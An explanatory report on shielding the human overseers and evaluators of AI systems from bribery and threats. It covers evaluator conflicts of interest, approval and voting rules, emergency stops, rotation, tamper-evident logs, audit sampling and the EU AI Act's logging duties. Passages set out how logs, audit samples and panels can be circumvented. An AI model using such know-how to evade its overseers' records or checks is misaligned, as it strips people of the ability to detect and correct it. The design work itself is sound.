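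As one example, Bak-Coleman cites a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures in METR's report, so METR evidently revealed more than the question required. METR deserves credit for that, but a standard shouldn't depend on evaluators volunteering this kind of information.

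Bak-Coleman's example of competitor ties is less conclusive. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would assess it from the inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An investor that competes with the developer might prefer a harsh report to a lenient one. This problem differs from the one in Gujarat, but it is still a reason to doubt the result.

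Transluce reports that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and nothing from the companies. These percentages are useful to readers, but they don't show how many people gave the money. Losing one of fifty small donors over a critical report would hardly matter, but losing one who supplied most of the 32% could force Transluce to lay off staff.

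### Access to the next evaluation

Future access is the hardest of these problems because disclosure doesn't remove it. Every evaluator who hopes to test the developer's next model has the same interest in staying on good terms with the developer. Adan and colleagues draw on Meredith Whittaker's earlier argument that researchers who depend on industry resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access, even if nobody censors them. AEF-1 can't do much about this pressure because it sets conditions for a single evaluation.

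Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African projects that evaluated AI. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access never had more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their classification of resources is still useful. They treat a grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but free computing credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider could withdraw them.

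In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), that the arrangement would fail because Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time. Gyges has a point about operational dependence, because an evaluator that needs a company pass and laptop to work depends on the company even if it owns no shares.

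Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those people. Removing financial ties would leave these social ties in place.

A written agreement can reduce a developer's power to cut off an evaluator's access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights before a review begins, so that the developer can't restrict them after a worrying finding. To protect the next review as well, the agreement would have to cover future models, or the access would have to come from the law. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026) commented on a draft EU act that would let the European Commission evaluate a model using its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. An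 evaluator with access by law has less reason to please the developer, though it may want to please the government instead.

### How OpenAI used equity to keep former employees quiet

An overseer employed by the developer may also receive much of their pay in shares, which gives them a further financial tie to the company. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left without signing, said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

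The equity began as ordinary pay, but using it this way was closer to a threat than a bribe, because people who refused would lose something they already had. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. This is weak evidence of how many people the threat kept quiet, because the company would have had no reason to take equity from those who complied.

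Within days of the report, OpenAI said it would remove the clause from its exit paperwork and would not cancel vested equity. It also released former employees from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some AI company employees who report serious risks.

The case still matters to anyone choosing an evaluator, because evaluators often recruit from AI companies. A former employee with a mutual agreement of this kind might be unable to sign a critical report on their old employer. Asking only about current employment would not reveal this, so whoever commissions the evaluation should also ask about exit agreements and any shares that team members still hold.

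### Choices for someone commissioning an evaluation

The most important choice is who selects the evaluator. If the developer does, the evaluator has a reason to build a reputation for leniency. A regulator or a clearinghouse could assign one from a list instead. This was easy in Gujarat, where more auditors volunteered than the experiment needed and every auditor measured the same pollutants. Evaluating an advanced AI model takes rarer skills, and a new team may need months to understand the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to learn a client's business. Such an assignment prevents the developer from replacing a team it finds too strict, but also from replacing an incompetent one. The regulator or clearinghouse that makes the assignments also becomes a target for bribes and threats.

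Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pool money in a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would help start. A single company could then no longer punish its evaluator by withholding a fee. The industry could still stop contributing, so a compulsory levy would be safer. The fund should also pay for re-checks, because no evidence supports central payment without them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the gross cost of their reform at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300.

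Some protections are easy to adopt. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards*, which sets out terms for assessing medical AI, requires assessors to fix the scoring criteria before they see any of the system's outputs, so an assessor who wants to please the client can't lower the pass mark afterwards. Disclosure is also easy, but readers who learn that an evaluator has a conflict can't tell how much it affected the report. American heart associations go beyond disclosure when they write medical guidelines. According to Bak-Coleman, they let an expert with ties to a relevant company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. An evaluation team could likewise let such a person explain how the developer's systems work while others write the conclusions.

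Guaranteed access creates a security risk, because a developer that can't remove an evaluator also can't quickly remove one who leaks secrets. The contract could let the developer suspend access for a specific security breach, and an outsider would decide within a few days whether the suspension was justified.

A cooling-off period bars people from evaluating a developer for some time after working there, or from working there for some time after evaluating it. Under a two-year ban of the second kind, an evaluator who earns $150,000 a year and could earn $400,000 at the developer would give up $500,000. Unless the evaluator's employer makes up some of the difference, good people may avoid the work. A milder rule would require evaluators to report any job talks with the developer at once and leave the evaluation.

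The first kind shrinks the pool of experts. Suppose 40 people can test for a particular dangerous capability, and 30 of them have worked for a leading developer in the past four years, ten at each of three companies. Excluding former employees of the company under review leaves 30 people. Also excluding former employees of its competitors, as Bak-Coleman's objection about competitors might suggest, leaves only ten to cover all three companies. Until more experts have trained outside the industry, it may be better to exclude only former employees of the company under review and have the others disclose their past jobs.

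## Requiring several people for a decision

An evaluator with no financial ties to the AI industry can still take a bribe or receive a threat. An organisation can limit the damage by never letting one person decide alone. Organisations commonly use four methods to protect decisions. Two-person approval, also called the four-eyes principle, requires two people to agree. A panel decides by vote, usually a majority. Random assignment keeps outsiders from knowing in advance who will handle a case, and rotation moves people between posts so that nobody deals with the same company for long.

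The best voting rule depends on whether the outside party wants a proposal approved or rejected. Suppose pressure works on each person with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

| Rule | Chance of forcing a wrongful yes | Chance of forcing a wrongful no |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 10% | 10% |
| Two people, both must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Three people, majority | 2.8% | 2.8% |
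| Three people, all must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two people to approve a decision makes wrongful approval a tenth as likely but nearly doubles the chance of wrongful refusal, because either person can block it. This suits decisions where nearly all the pressure is towards approval, such as the release of a new AI model. A decision about a disputed social media post faces pressure in both directions, because the writer wants the post restored and the writer's enemies want it removed. A panel of three protects reasonably well against both kinds of pressure.

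Checking everything twice takes a lot of time. If moderators spend fifteen seconds on each of 10,000 posts, a second opinion on every post adds about 42 hours of work. But some of the most exposed decisions are rare. In the invented benefits office, the team leader's power to raise the flagging score ranked first, and a team leader might use it only a few times a year. Requiring a second signature for that decision would add almost no work.

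### What Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately confirm a match made by a remote biometric identification system. The requirement applies only to systems of this kind.

Recital 17, one of the recitals that explain the Act's articles, defines these systems as ones that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database, according to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website. The definition would cover a stadium camera used to find banned fans, but not a phone that checks its owner's face, because the phone only confirms that someone is who they claim to be. Another recital, also published by Mishcon de Reya, justifies the rule by the serious consequences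 a wrong match can have for the person identified.

The only exception is for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where the rule doesn't apply if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border officers are among the people criminals most want to influence, so the exception could remove the protection where overseers need it most.

The rule also prevents false matches better than it prevents false rejections. A banned fan trying to get into the stadium only has to influence one of the two reviewers, because the stadium can't act unless both confirm the match. An operator could guard against this by sending every split decision to a third person. Article 14(5) also doesn't require the reviewers to have different managers, so one manager could pressure both.

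### When pressure reaches the whole team

The figure of 1% for two approvers assumes that pressure on one has nothing to do with pressure on the other. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that something reaches the whole team at once, such as a manager who controls everyone's contracts or a gang that knows where they all work. The chance that both yield is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6%.

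Adding a third approver only reduces this to about 5.1%. Keeping two approvers but cutting the shared risk from 5% to 1% reduces it to about 2%. Making two approvers more independent of each other therefore usually helps more than adding a third.

Approvers should have different employers and managers and work in different places. If they work for different employers, no single employer can threaten to dismiss them both. If they must share an employer, they should at least have different managers. Working in different places makes it harder for a local group to find both of them and for one corrupt approver to recruit the other.

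The people who must approve a decision must not all be open to pressure from the same party. If two evaluation firms get most of their income from the same developer, their staff have different employers, but the developer can still put pressure on both firms.

### Releasing should take several people, stopping only one

Suppose two overseers are watching an AI system that has begun to cause harm, and an outsider wants to keep it running. If both overseers must agree to stop it, the outsider needs to influence only one of them and succeeds 19% of the time. If either can stop it alone, the outsider has to influence both and succeeds 1% of the time. An emergency stop should therefore need only one person, while releasing a system or overriding a safety block should need several.

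"Override" can be misleading here. A doctor who rejects the scanner's recommendation is overriding the AI system, but doing so stops a treatment, so the doctor should be able to do it alone. Approving something that the system or a colleague has blocked is closer to a release.

If one person can stop an AI system, there is also a risk that someone will pressure an overseer into stopping it needlessly. A criminal might want to shut down a hospital's system to demand a ransom, or a competitor might want to interrupt a rival's service. With two overseers, such an attempt succeeds 19% of the time if either can stop the system and 1% of the time if both must agree. Letting either overseer stop the system therefore raises the risk of a needless stop by 18 percentage points and lowers the risk of a blocked stop by the same amount. If outsiders try to force needless stops as often as they try to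 block necessary ones, this rule is better whenever a blocked stop would do more harm than a needless one.

Stopping an AI system is usually safe, but not always, so anyone designing a stop button should first work out what happens after someone presses it. If someone switched off fraud detection at a benefits office and the office kept paying claims, a fraud ring would benefit even more than it would from a rise in the score needed to flag a claim. The office would need a fallback, such as sending new claims to clerks for a manual check.

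Restarting a stopped system is a kind of release, so at least two people should have to approve it. They should decide quickly, because the longer a needless stop lasts, the more it benefits whoever wanted it. Someone independent should also review every stop, but overseers should not be punished for honest false alarms, or they will hesitate when the danger is real.

### Laboratory evidence on the four-eyes principle

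Anti-corruption bodies often recommend two-person approval, but Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found that it increased corruption in an experiment with 192 people in Munich. A briber could send money to an official, who could accept it and then decide whether to return the favour. Returning the favour earned the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. In some groups, two officials had to agree. If they disagreed twice, they could chat online for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the honest choice stood.

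Single officials completed a corrupt deal in 25% of cases. Pairs did so in 47% of cases when each official received the full bribe, and in 42% when they had to split it. If the officials in each pair had decided independently, the rate should have fallen below 25%, because either could veto the deal.

Schikora attributes this to pairs being better at working out what paid in the long run. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, so officials who returned a favour could expect another bribe. In their messages, arguments about profit displaced concern for others.

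However, the bribe automatically reached both officials, as if the outsider had already found and approached the whole team. In a real organisation, the second approver may never hear from the outsider and may report the first approver. The participants could not report anyone, and they faced no risk of discovery beyond the fixed cost of 4 units. The experiment is therefore good evidence that two-person approval fails once pressure has reached both people and they can talk, but weak evidence about how often that happens.

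*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student seminar paper, more directly shows the effect of talking. In Passau, 177 people played a similar game for snacks. A bribe worked only if both officials accepted it, and some pairs could chat for thirty seconds first.

| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who accepted | 50% | 52% |
| Bribes that both accepted | 25% | 41% |
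| Bribes that both rejected | 25% | 38% |

Without a chat, both officials accepted the bribe 25% of the time, the rate expected if they decided independently (0.5 × 0.5). With a chat, both accepted 41% of the time, compared with the 27% expected from independent decisions. Talking hardly changed how willing each official was to take a bribe, but it made the two more likely to agree, which reduced the benefit of requiring both. Horten reports the difference in joint acceptance as statistically significant, but the test counts repeated choices by the same people as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

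Horten also describes a 2018 experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch that is more favourable to the principle. They applied it to the bribers, so that two people who couldn't communicate had to agree before they could pay an official. The rule reduced bribes when participants played repeatedly, but had no effect when they played once. This result may be more useful to a vendor trying to stop its sales staff from bribing doctors than to the clinic that employs the doctors.

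Research on dishonesty suggests another reason to keep approvers apart. *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) describes an experiment in Germany in which one participant rolled a die in private and reported the number. A partner saw the report, then rolled in private and reported a second number. They earned money only if the numbers matched, and higher numbers paid more. Honest pairs would match 16.7% of the time. The pairs in the experiment reported a match 81.5% of the time, compared with 55% for people who made both rolls alone.

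When the second person earned a flat €1, reported matches fell to about 42%. Giving the first person a flat payment instead had much the same effect. An employer should therefore avoid giving two approvers a shared bonus that depends on how much they approve. In five of the twenty pairs with shared rewards, the first person reported a six every time, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Only five of the other fifteen partners did that. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to let a second approver see the first one's decision.

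Weisel and Shalvi got similar results in Britain, although Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues stress the importance of context in their 2017 replication, which has the same main title, *The collaborative roots of corruption*. The game had no briber, and the second person rolled a die rather than checking the first person's work. None of these experiments included threats either, and a frightened approver might be relieved to have a colleague who can say no.

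A sensible way to apply this research is to have each approver record a decision and a reason before learning what the other decided. They can discuss disagreements afterwards, while the original decisions stay on file. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) supports this practice, although a deployer could read it less strictly.

### Rotation and random assignment

Bribery usually depends on trust, because neither side can go to court if the other cheats. Rotating officials makes that trust harder to build. Abbink (1999) tested this in *Staff Rotation*, after the German federal government ordered regular rotation in sensitive posts. In each of thirty rounds, a "firm" could offer an official up to 9 units, and the official could make an honest decision or one that helped the firm and hurt everyone else. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3% chance of losing all earnings. Abbink paired firms and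 officials at random in every round and compared the results with an earlier experiment in which the pairs never changed.

With random pairing, the average bribe offered fell by 44%, from 2.93 to 1.65 units. The share of decisions that favoured the firm fell by two-thirds, from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials were also less likely to return a favour after receiving an offer.

Later experiments mostly had similar results. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* reports that officials in both countries returned favours less often when they dealt with strangers. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer corrupt decisions.

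Real rotation is much slower than changing partners every round. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, describes how customs administrations move officers between offices at regular intervals. An outsider may have a year or more to get to know an officer before the next move. Abbink also left out the costs of rotation, such as extra training and lost experience. Each move also creates another former holder of the post who knows how it works, and such knowledge made one former member of the Rotterdam pre-arrival team attractive to a trafficker.

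Threats depend less on trust than bribes do, because the overseer only has to believe that the threatened harm will follow. Rotation therefore may not reduce coercion by two-thirds, though it may still help if the outsider loses track of who holds the post.

Random assignment keeps a briber from knowing in advance who will decide a case. Suppose an outsider has corrupted two of the twelve clerks in a benefits office, and each case needs two approvals. If the clerks work in fixed pairs and the corrupt ones are partners, they control a sixth of all cases. If the software draws a new pair for each case, it will pick those two once in 66 cases on average. Even with four corrupt clerks, both members of a random pair are corrupt only about 9% of the time, while a single clerk chosen at random would be corrupt a third of the time.

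These odds hold only if nobody can redraw the pair. The office should send a resubmitted claim back to the clerks who first saw it, or an applicant could keep resubmitting until the software picked the clerks they wanted. A supervisor who can reassign cases by hand could also choose the pair, so manual reassignments should need a second person's approval. Random assignment was also part of the audit reform in Gujarat, although nobody measured its separate effect.

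### Why visible votes can make a panel cheap to influence

Bribing a panel does not always cost more than bribing one person. Ernesto Dal Bó, one of the economists behind the "plata o plomo" model, showed this in *Bribing Voters* (2004), which analyses a committee whose members all oppose a proposal that an outsider wants.

A person who decides alone will want a bribe that fully compensates them for the consequences of a bad decision. A committee member usually expects the others to settle the matter. If a member's vote won't change the outcome, they suffer the same loss either way, so even a tiny bribe for voting yes is worth taking. An outsider who can see every vote can exploit this by making each member's bribe depend on how everybody voted. Voting yes is then best for each member individually, so the proposal passes and the outsider pays almost nothing.

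Suppose a bad decision costs each member the equivalent of 10 units.

| Who decides | What the outsider can observe | What the outsider must pay |
|---|---|---|
| One person | The decision | 10 |
| Three people, majority | Every vote | Almost nothing |
| Three people, majority | Only the outcome | 20 |
| Three people, all must agree | Every vote | 30 |

If the outsider can see only the outcome, the rewards must be large enough to fully compensate two members. If all three must agree, every vote is decisive, so no member can assume that the others will settle the matter. The result applies to any rule short of unanimity, including one that lets either of two people act alone. An emergency stop works this way, so outsiders should not be able to find out who pressed it.

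The near-zero price depends on the strong assumptions that there is only one outsider, that the members trust the outsider's promises, and that the members can't make binding agreements with each other. The offers also have to be complicated, because an outsider who can only make simple promises about each member's own vote has to pay 20 even when the votes are visible. The model shows that adding people doesn't guarantee safety, but it is not evidence that real panels can be bribed for almost nothing.

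Dal Bó also suggests letting members vote in secret, before they consider a proposal, on whether to switch to unanimity. An outsider can then no longer get the result it wants without paying anything. The protection is strongest when any one member can demand the switch. An AI company could let each panel member require a unanimous decision on a release, but this would also let any member block the release.

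### Hiding votes from outsiders but not from auditors

Researchers who design voting systems call a system "receipt-free" if voters can't prove to anyone how they voted, even if they want to. Without that proof, a briber doesn't know whether an overseer voted as agreed, and someone making threats doesn't know whom to punish. A threatened overseer can therefore vote honestly and blame the others. A promise of confidentiality isn't enough, because a corrupt overseer would send the briber a screenshot.

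Secret voting only partly protects approvers. When two approvers must agree, an approval reveals both votes. A refusal reveals only that at least one person said no, which helps because that is when a threatened approver is most likely to need secrecy. But an outsider might punish both of them, or pay for the outcome regardless of who voted for it. *Does Vote Buying Undermine Confidence in Ballot Secrecy* reports that extensive research finds the secret ballot has not stopped vote buying in national elections.

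Secrecy also weakens accountability. If nobody can link a vote to a person, a corrupt overseer can keep voting corruptly, and honest members share the blame. Dal Bó adds this to the model by supposing that members also suffer personal consequences for a bad decision, such as losing their seats. The public replaces only the members who voted for the decision if it can see their votes, and replaces everyone if it can't.

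If that personal price is 2 units and the loss from the decision is still 10, an outsider must pay 6 when votes are public and 24 when they are secret. If the personal price is 30, the outsider must pay 80 in both cases. Once the personal price reaches twice the loss from the decision, public votes protect as well as secret ones, and they also let the public remove the corrupt members and keep the rest.

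Public votes make sense when the people watching can punish bad votes severely and know which votes are bad. A legislature's voters may meet both conditions if they are well informed, but a moderator's users rarely do, because they see a few decisions at most and may be angry about correct ones. If the employer is applying the pressure, showing it individual votes does harm, because it will punish the honest ones.

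A reasonable compromise is to hide the approvers' names from everyone except an internal auditor. The published decision gives the outcome and reasons, while the working records identify each approver only by a code that changes from case to case. The auditor can link the codes to names, look for approvers who keep favouring the same company, and give a court the names when it needs them. Signed log entries can prove to the auditor that each vote is genuine. The software should not let approvers look up or export their own past votes, since they could use these records to prove how they voted to someone bribing or coercing them.

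The auditor must not report to the managers whose decisions the panel might obstruct, or the employer will still have the names. The auditor is also a valuable target, because one bribe or threat could expose every approver. Linking a code to a name should therefore also require two people, preferably including one from outside the company.

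## Keeping records that a pressured overseer cannot alter unnoticed

An auditor checking whether approvers keep favouring one company has to rely on records of what those approvers did. Engineers have long known how to build a log that reveals edits, although Ditz and colleagues don't list one among their countermeasures against bribery and coercion. But such a log addresses only one of the three ways an overseer can falsify a record.

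| What the overseer does | Example from the invented benefits office | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Changes or deletes an entry | A clerk puts a colleague's name on a flag that the clerk cleared | Append-only log with an outside witness |
| Never makes an entry | The team leader raises the flagging score, and the system keeps no old settings | Software that writes the entry before it acts, and comparison with outside records |
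| Enters a false reason when deciding | A clerk writes "lease checked" for a tenant who doesn't exist | Re-review by a second person |

The Rotterdam customs officer sometimes recorded a container as cleared when it wasn't. A tamper-proof log would only have preserved the false entry.

### How an append-only log works

An append-only log is a record that people can add to but can't change or delete from without leaving a trace. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that software computes from text. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to write a second text that matches a given hash. Real hashes are often 64 characters long, but the invented ones below have four.

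| Entry | Content | Fingerprint copied from the entry before | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, clerk 4 keeps the flag on claim 311 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:10, clerk 7 clears the flag on claim 312 | 7c1e | b402 |
| 3 | 09:15, clerk 2 clears the flag on claim 313 | b402 | 93af |

The software builds this log in four steps:

1. It writes entry 1 and computes its fingerprint, 7c1e.
2. It writes entry 2, copies 7c1e into it, and computes a fingerprint of the whole entry, including the copied part. The result is b402.
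3. It does the same for entry 3, which contains b402 and gets the fingerprint 93af.
4. It sends 93af to an outside witness, an organisation that neither the clerks nor the office controls. The witness stores the fingerprint with its time of arrival and returns a signed receipt.

Suppose clerk 7 took a bribe for claim 312 and later edits entry 2 so that it names clerk 9. The fingerprint of entry 2 is now e58d, but entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, b402. Anyone who recomputes the fingerprints will see that the two don't match.

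Someone with full control of the log could repair the break by copying e58d into entry 3. That changes the fingerprint of entry 3 to, say, 1f60. The log then looks consistent, and only the witness's copy of 93af reveals the change. The auditor learns that somebody altered the log after the witness received 93af, but not which entry changed, its original text or who changed it. If the office had given the witness a fingerprint after every entry, the auditor would find that 7c1e still matched and b402 didn't, which points to entry 2. To recover the original text, the office also needs a copy of the log that the clerk can't reach. Some cloud storage services can lock a copy so that even the account's administrator can't change or delete it for a set period.

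*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes this kind of outside evidence for AI agents and the people who approve their actions. The organisation would lodge a fingerprint of each approval request, and of the decision on it, on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly). A blockchain isn't essential, and a city's benefits office could lodge the fingerprints with the national audit office instead.

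The witness sees only fingerprints, so the office doesn't have to disclose claimants' data. But short entries are easy to guess. Someone who knows that clerk 7 either kept or cleared the flag on claim 312 could compute the fingerprint of each version and see which matches. If the fingerprints are public, a criminal could use this to check whether a threatened clerk had obeyed. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), a paper on audits of confidential records, counters such guesses by adding a secret random value to each item before computing its fingerprint.

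### Why the overseer must not run the log

The witness protects only the entries covered by fingerprints it has already received. If the office sends one fingerprint each midnight, the log's administrator can rewrite the whole day's entries at 11 pm, recompute the chain and send the witness a fingerprint of the false version. Sending one every five minutes cuts the time available for such a rewrite to five minutes. An administrator could also switch off the recording for a while.

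An overseer shouldn't administer the log. Nor should the overseer's manager, because the employer may be the one applying the pressure. Someone in another part of the organisation who gains nothing from the overseer's decisions should administer it. Changes to the logging settings should require a second person's approval and be recorded in the log.

The same separation applies to the keys that sign the entries. In a guide summarised by Claw Times, the security site Help Net Security advises signing each action of an AI agent with a key that the agent doesn't hold, and storing the receipts where the agent can't reach them. A human overseer also needs a personal key, so that colleagues can't make entries in the overseer's name.

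A log like this also protects honest overseers. A gang has no reason to threaten a clerk into erasing an entry if it knows the clerk can't, but it can still demand a false entry.

### Decisions that leave no entry

Fingerprints can't reveal that an entry was never made. The best remedy is to have the software log each action before carrying it out, so that it raises the flagging score only after recording the old score, the new one and the name of the person who changed it. The team leader then can't change the score without leaving a record, unless they bypass the software.

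Some people will bypass the log, and decisions not to act may leave nothing to record. An auditor therefore needs a second source that the overseer doesn't control. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* acknowledges that its method can't detect items omitted from the records from the start, and that finding them requires external evidence. In the benefits office, the auditor could compare the log with the bank's list of payments. If the office paid 900 flagged claims in March and the log contains only 880 cleared flags, 20 payments need an explanation. For unread alerts, the software can record when it showed each alert and when the alert expired without a response.

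### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with logs. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and check how it operates in use.

The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. Recording who verified each result helps investigators, but it also gives anyone who steals the log a list of people to bribe or threaten. An operator could record a code for each verifier and store the names elsewhere, although the article doesn't say whether a code would count as identifying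 the verifier.

Article 19 (on Mishcon de Reya's website) requires providers, and Article 26 (on the European Commission's site) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

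Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. In the benefits office, once a flag is cleared, payments continue until the next yearly review, so the office could delete the log entry half a year before anyone looks at the claim again. Coinbase received the ransom email five months after the earliest theft it disclosed, and eight months after the plaintiffs allege the thefts began. An office with yearly reviews should keep its logs for at least a year, plus the time an investigation takes.

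None of the three articles requires logs to resist tampering or bars an overseer from administering them. An editable log can still be convincing when the bank's records agree with it, so Claw Times goes too far in arguing that a log is worthless as evidence if people can alter it unnoticed and the deployer can't show that nobody did. Still, a receipt from an outside witness would help a deployer accused of covering up for a corrupt overseer.

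Technical standards may fill the gap. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was out by October 2026, when the European Parliament last updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the European standards bodies' draft on logging, includes requirements for storage and retention. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that neither this draft nor its international counterpart was final. The 2026 amendment that postponed the duties did not change the wording of the logging article, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows.

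The logs kept under the Act may also record almost nothing about the overseer. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* points out that logging usually covers the system's inputs, outputs, errors and software versions, and argues that this is not enough when failures come from the way people and AI work together. An investigator who suspects a doctor took a bribe needs to know what the doctor saw, for how long, and what they did next. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, tells deployers that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. It recommends evidence such as the reviewer's name, their authority to decide, the events that should trigger an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

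### What a sound log leaves open

A sound log proves which login entered what and when, but not that the entry was true. It also looks the same whether a clerk acted freely or under threat, unless the clerk managed to send a duress signal (a hidden alarm agreed in advance). *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* acknowledges a similar limit to its own evidence, since an organisation can accurately document a control that it designed or applied badly.

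To find a false reason, somebody has to re-review the case, which means examining it a second time, independently of the first reviewer. Re-review often covers a random sample of decisions. The second reviewer needs whatever the first one had, such as the retinal images, the AI system's suggestion and the patient's notes, so the log has to preserve these or point to a protected copy. The second reviewer should reach a decision before seeing the original one.

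An organisation that re-reviews 5% of decisions at random has a 5% chance of examining any particular corrupt one. The chance of examining at least one of n corrupt decisions is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 51% when n is fourteen. The middle column below assumes that reviewers always recognise a corrupt decision, which is optimistic where the work involves judgement. The last column assumes that they recognise half of them.

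| Corrupt decisions in a year | Chance of catching at least one | The same, if reviewers recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 14 | 51% | 30% |
| 40 | 87% | 64% |

A 5% sample is therefore a decent way to catch a clerk who clears 40 false claims for a fraud ring, but a team leader who raises the flagging score once would escape it 95% of the time, and that one decision might cost the public €3.24 million. Rare, high-value decisions need re-review every time, before they take effect if the harm is hard to undo.

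When decisions are frequent, re-reviewing only a sample saves a lot of work. If moderators decide 10,000 cases, a 5% sample contains 500, and carefully re-reviewing those at two minutes each takes about 17 hours.

The deterrence condition also implies that penalties must be heavy when audits rarely catch cheating. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* puts the minimum penalty at 19 times the gain from cheating if the chance of an audit catching it is 5%, and at nine times the gain if the chance is 10%.

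### Keeping the sample honest

Someone who wants to protect a corrupt decision can tamper with the selection of cases for audit instead of the log. A manager might draw a sample, find an awkward case in it, quietly discard the sample and draw another. With a 5% sample, the chance that the awkward case turns up in both draws is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. In an extreme version from the paper on random sampling, a cheat gets five hidden attempts at a 10% audit, and the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain to deter cheating.

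An office can turn the paper's defences into a simple routine. It first lodges the fingerprint of the week's log with the witness, so that nobody can alter the cases unnoticed after learning which ones the audit will cover. It then draws the sample using a random number that no one could have known earlier, such as the result of a public lottery. It publishes the rule that turns this number into a list of cases, so an auditor can reproduce the list. The office logs every draw, including abandoned ones. If a selected file is missing, the audit counts as a failure, because otherwise losing the file would be the easiest way to pass.

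The overseers may know that the office re-reviews 5% of cases, but they shouldn't be able to learn which 5% before they decide. If the office always samples cases decided on Mondays, for instance, a corrupt clerk will make the bribed decision on another day.

### Why most automated flags point to honest people

Computers can also check all decisions for suspicious patterns, such as an approver who favours one company, a sudden change in someone's decisions, or a person who opens files without a work reason. Coinbase first noticed some of its corrupt support agents by detecting this kind of file access. Such screening covers far more than a 5% sample, but its results are easy to misread.

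Suppose 10 of 1,000 overseers are compromised, and a screening program flags 8 of them. It also flags 5% of the 990 honest ones, which is about 50 people.

| | Compromised | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | About 50 |
| Not flagged | 2 | About 940 |

Only 8 of roughly 58 flagged people, about 14%, are compromised. The program finds 80% of compromised people and wrongly flags only 5% of innocent people, but there are 99 times as many innocent people, so most of the flags are wrong. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

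Making the program better at finding the guilty barely helps. Even if it found all 10, only 17% of flags would be right. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the program wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest overseers instead of 5%, 62% of flags would be right. A second, independent test has a similar effect. Suppose blind re-review of each flagged person's recent cases also identifies 80% of the compromised and wrongly implicates 5% of the honest. About six compromised and two or three honest people would fail both tests, so roughly 72% of those who failed both would be guilty. Failing both tests is therefore a strong reason to investigate someone, but it isn't proof of guilt.

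Nobody knows what share are compromised, so the 1% figure is only an illustration. If the true share were 0.2%, a flag from the original program would be right about 3% of the time.

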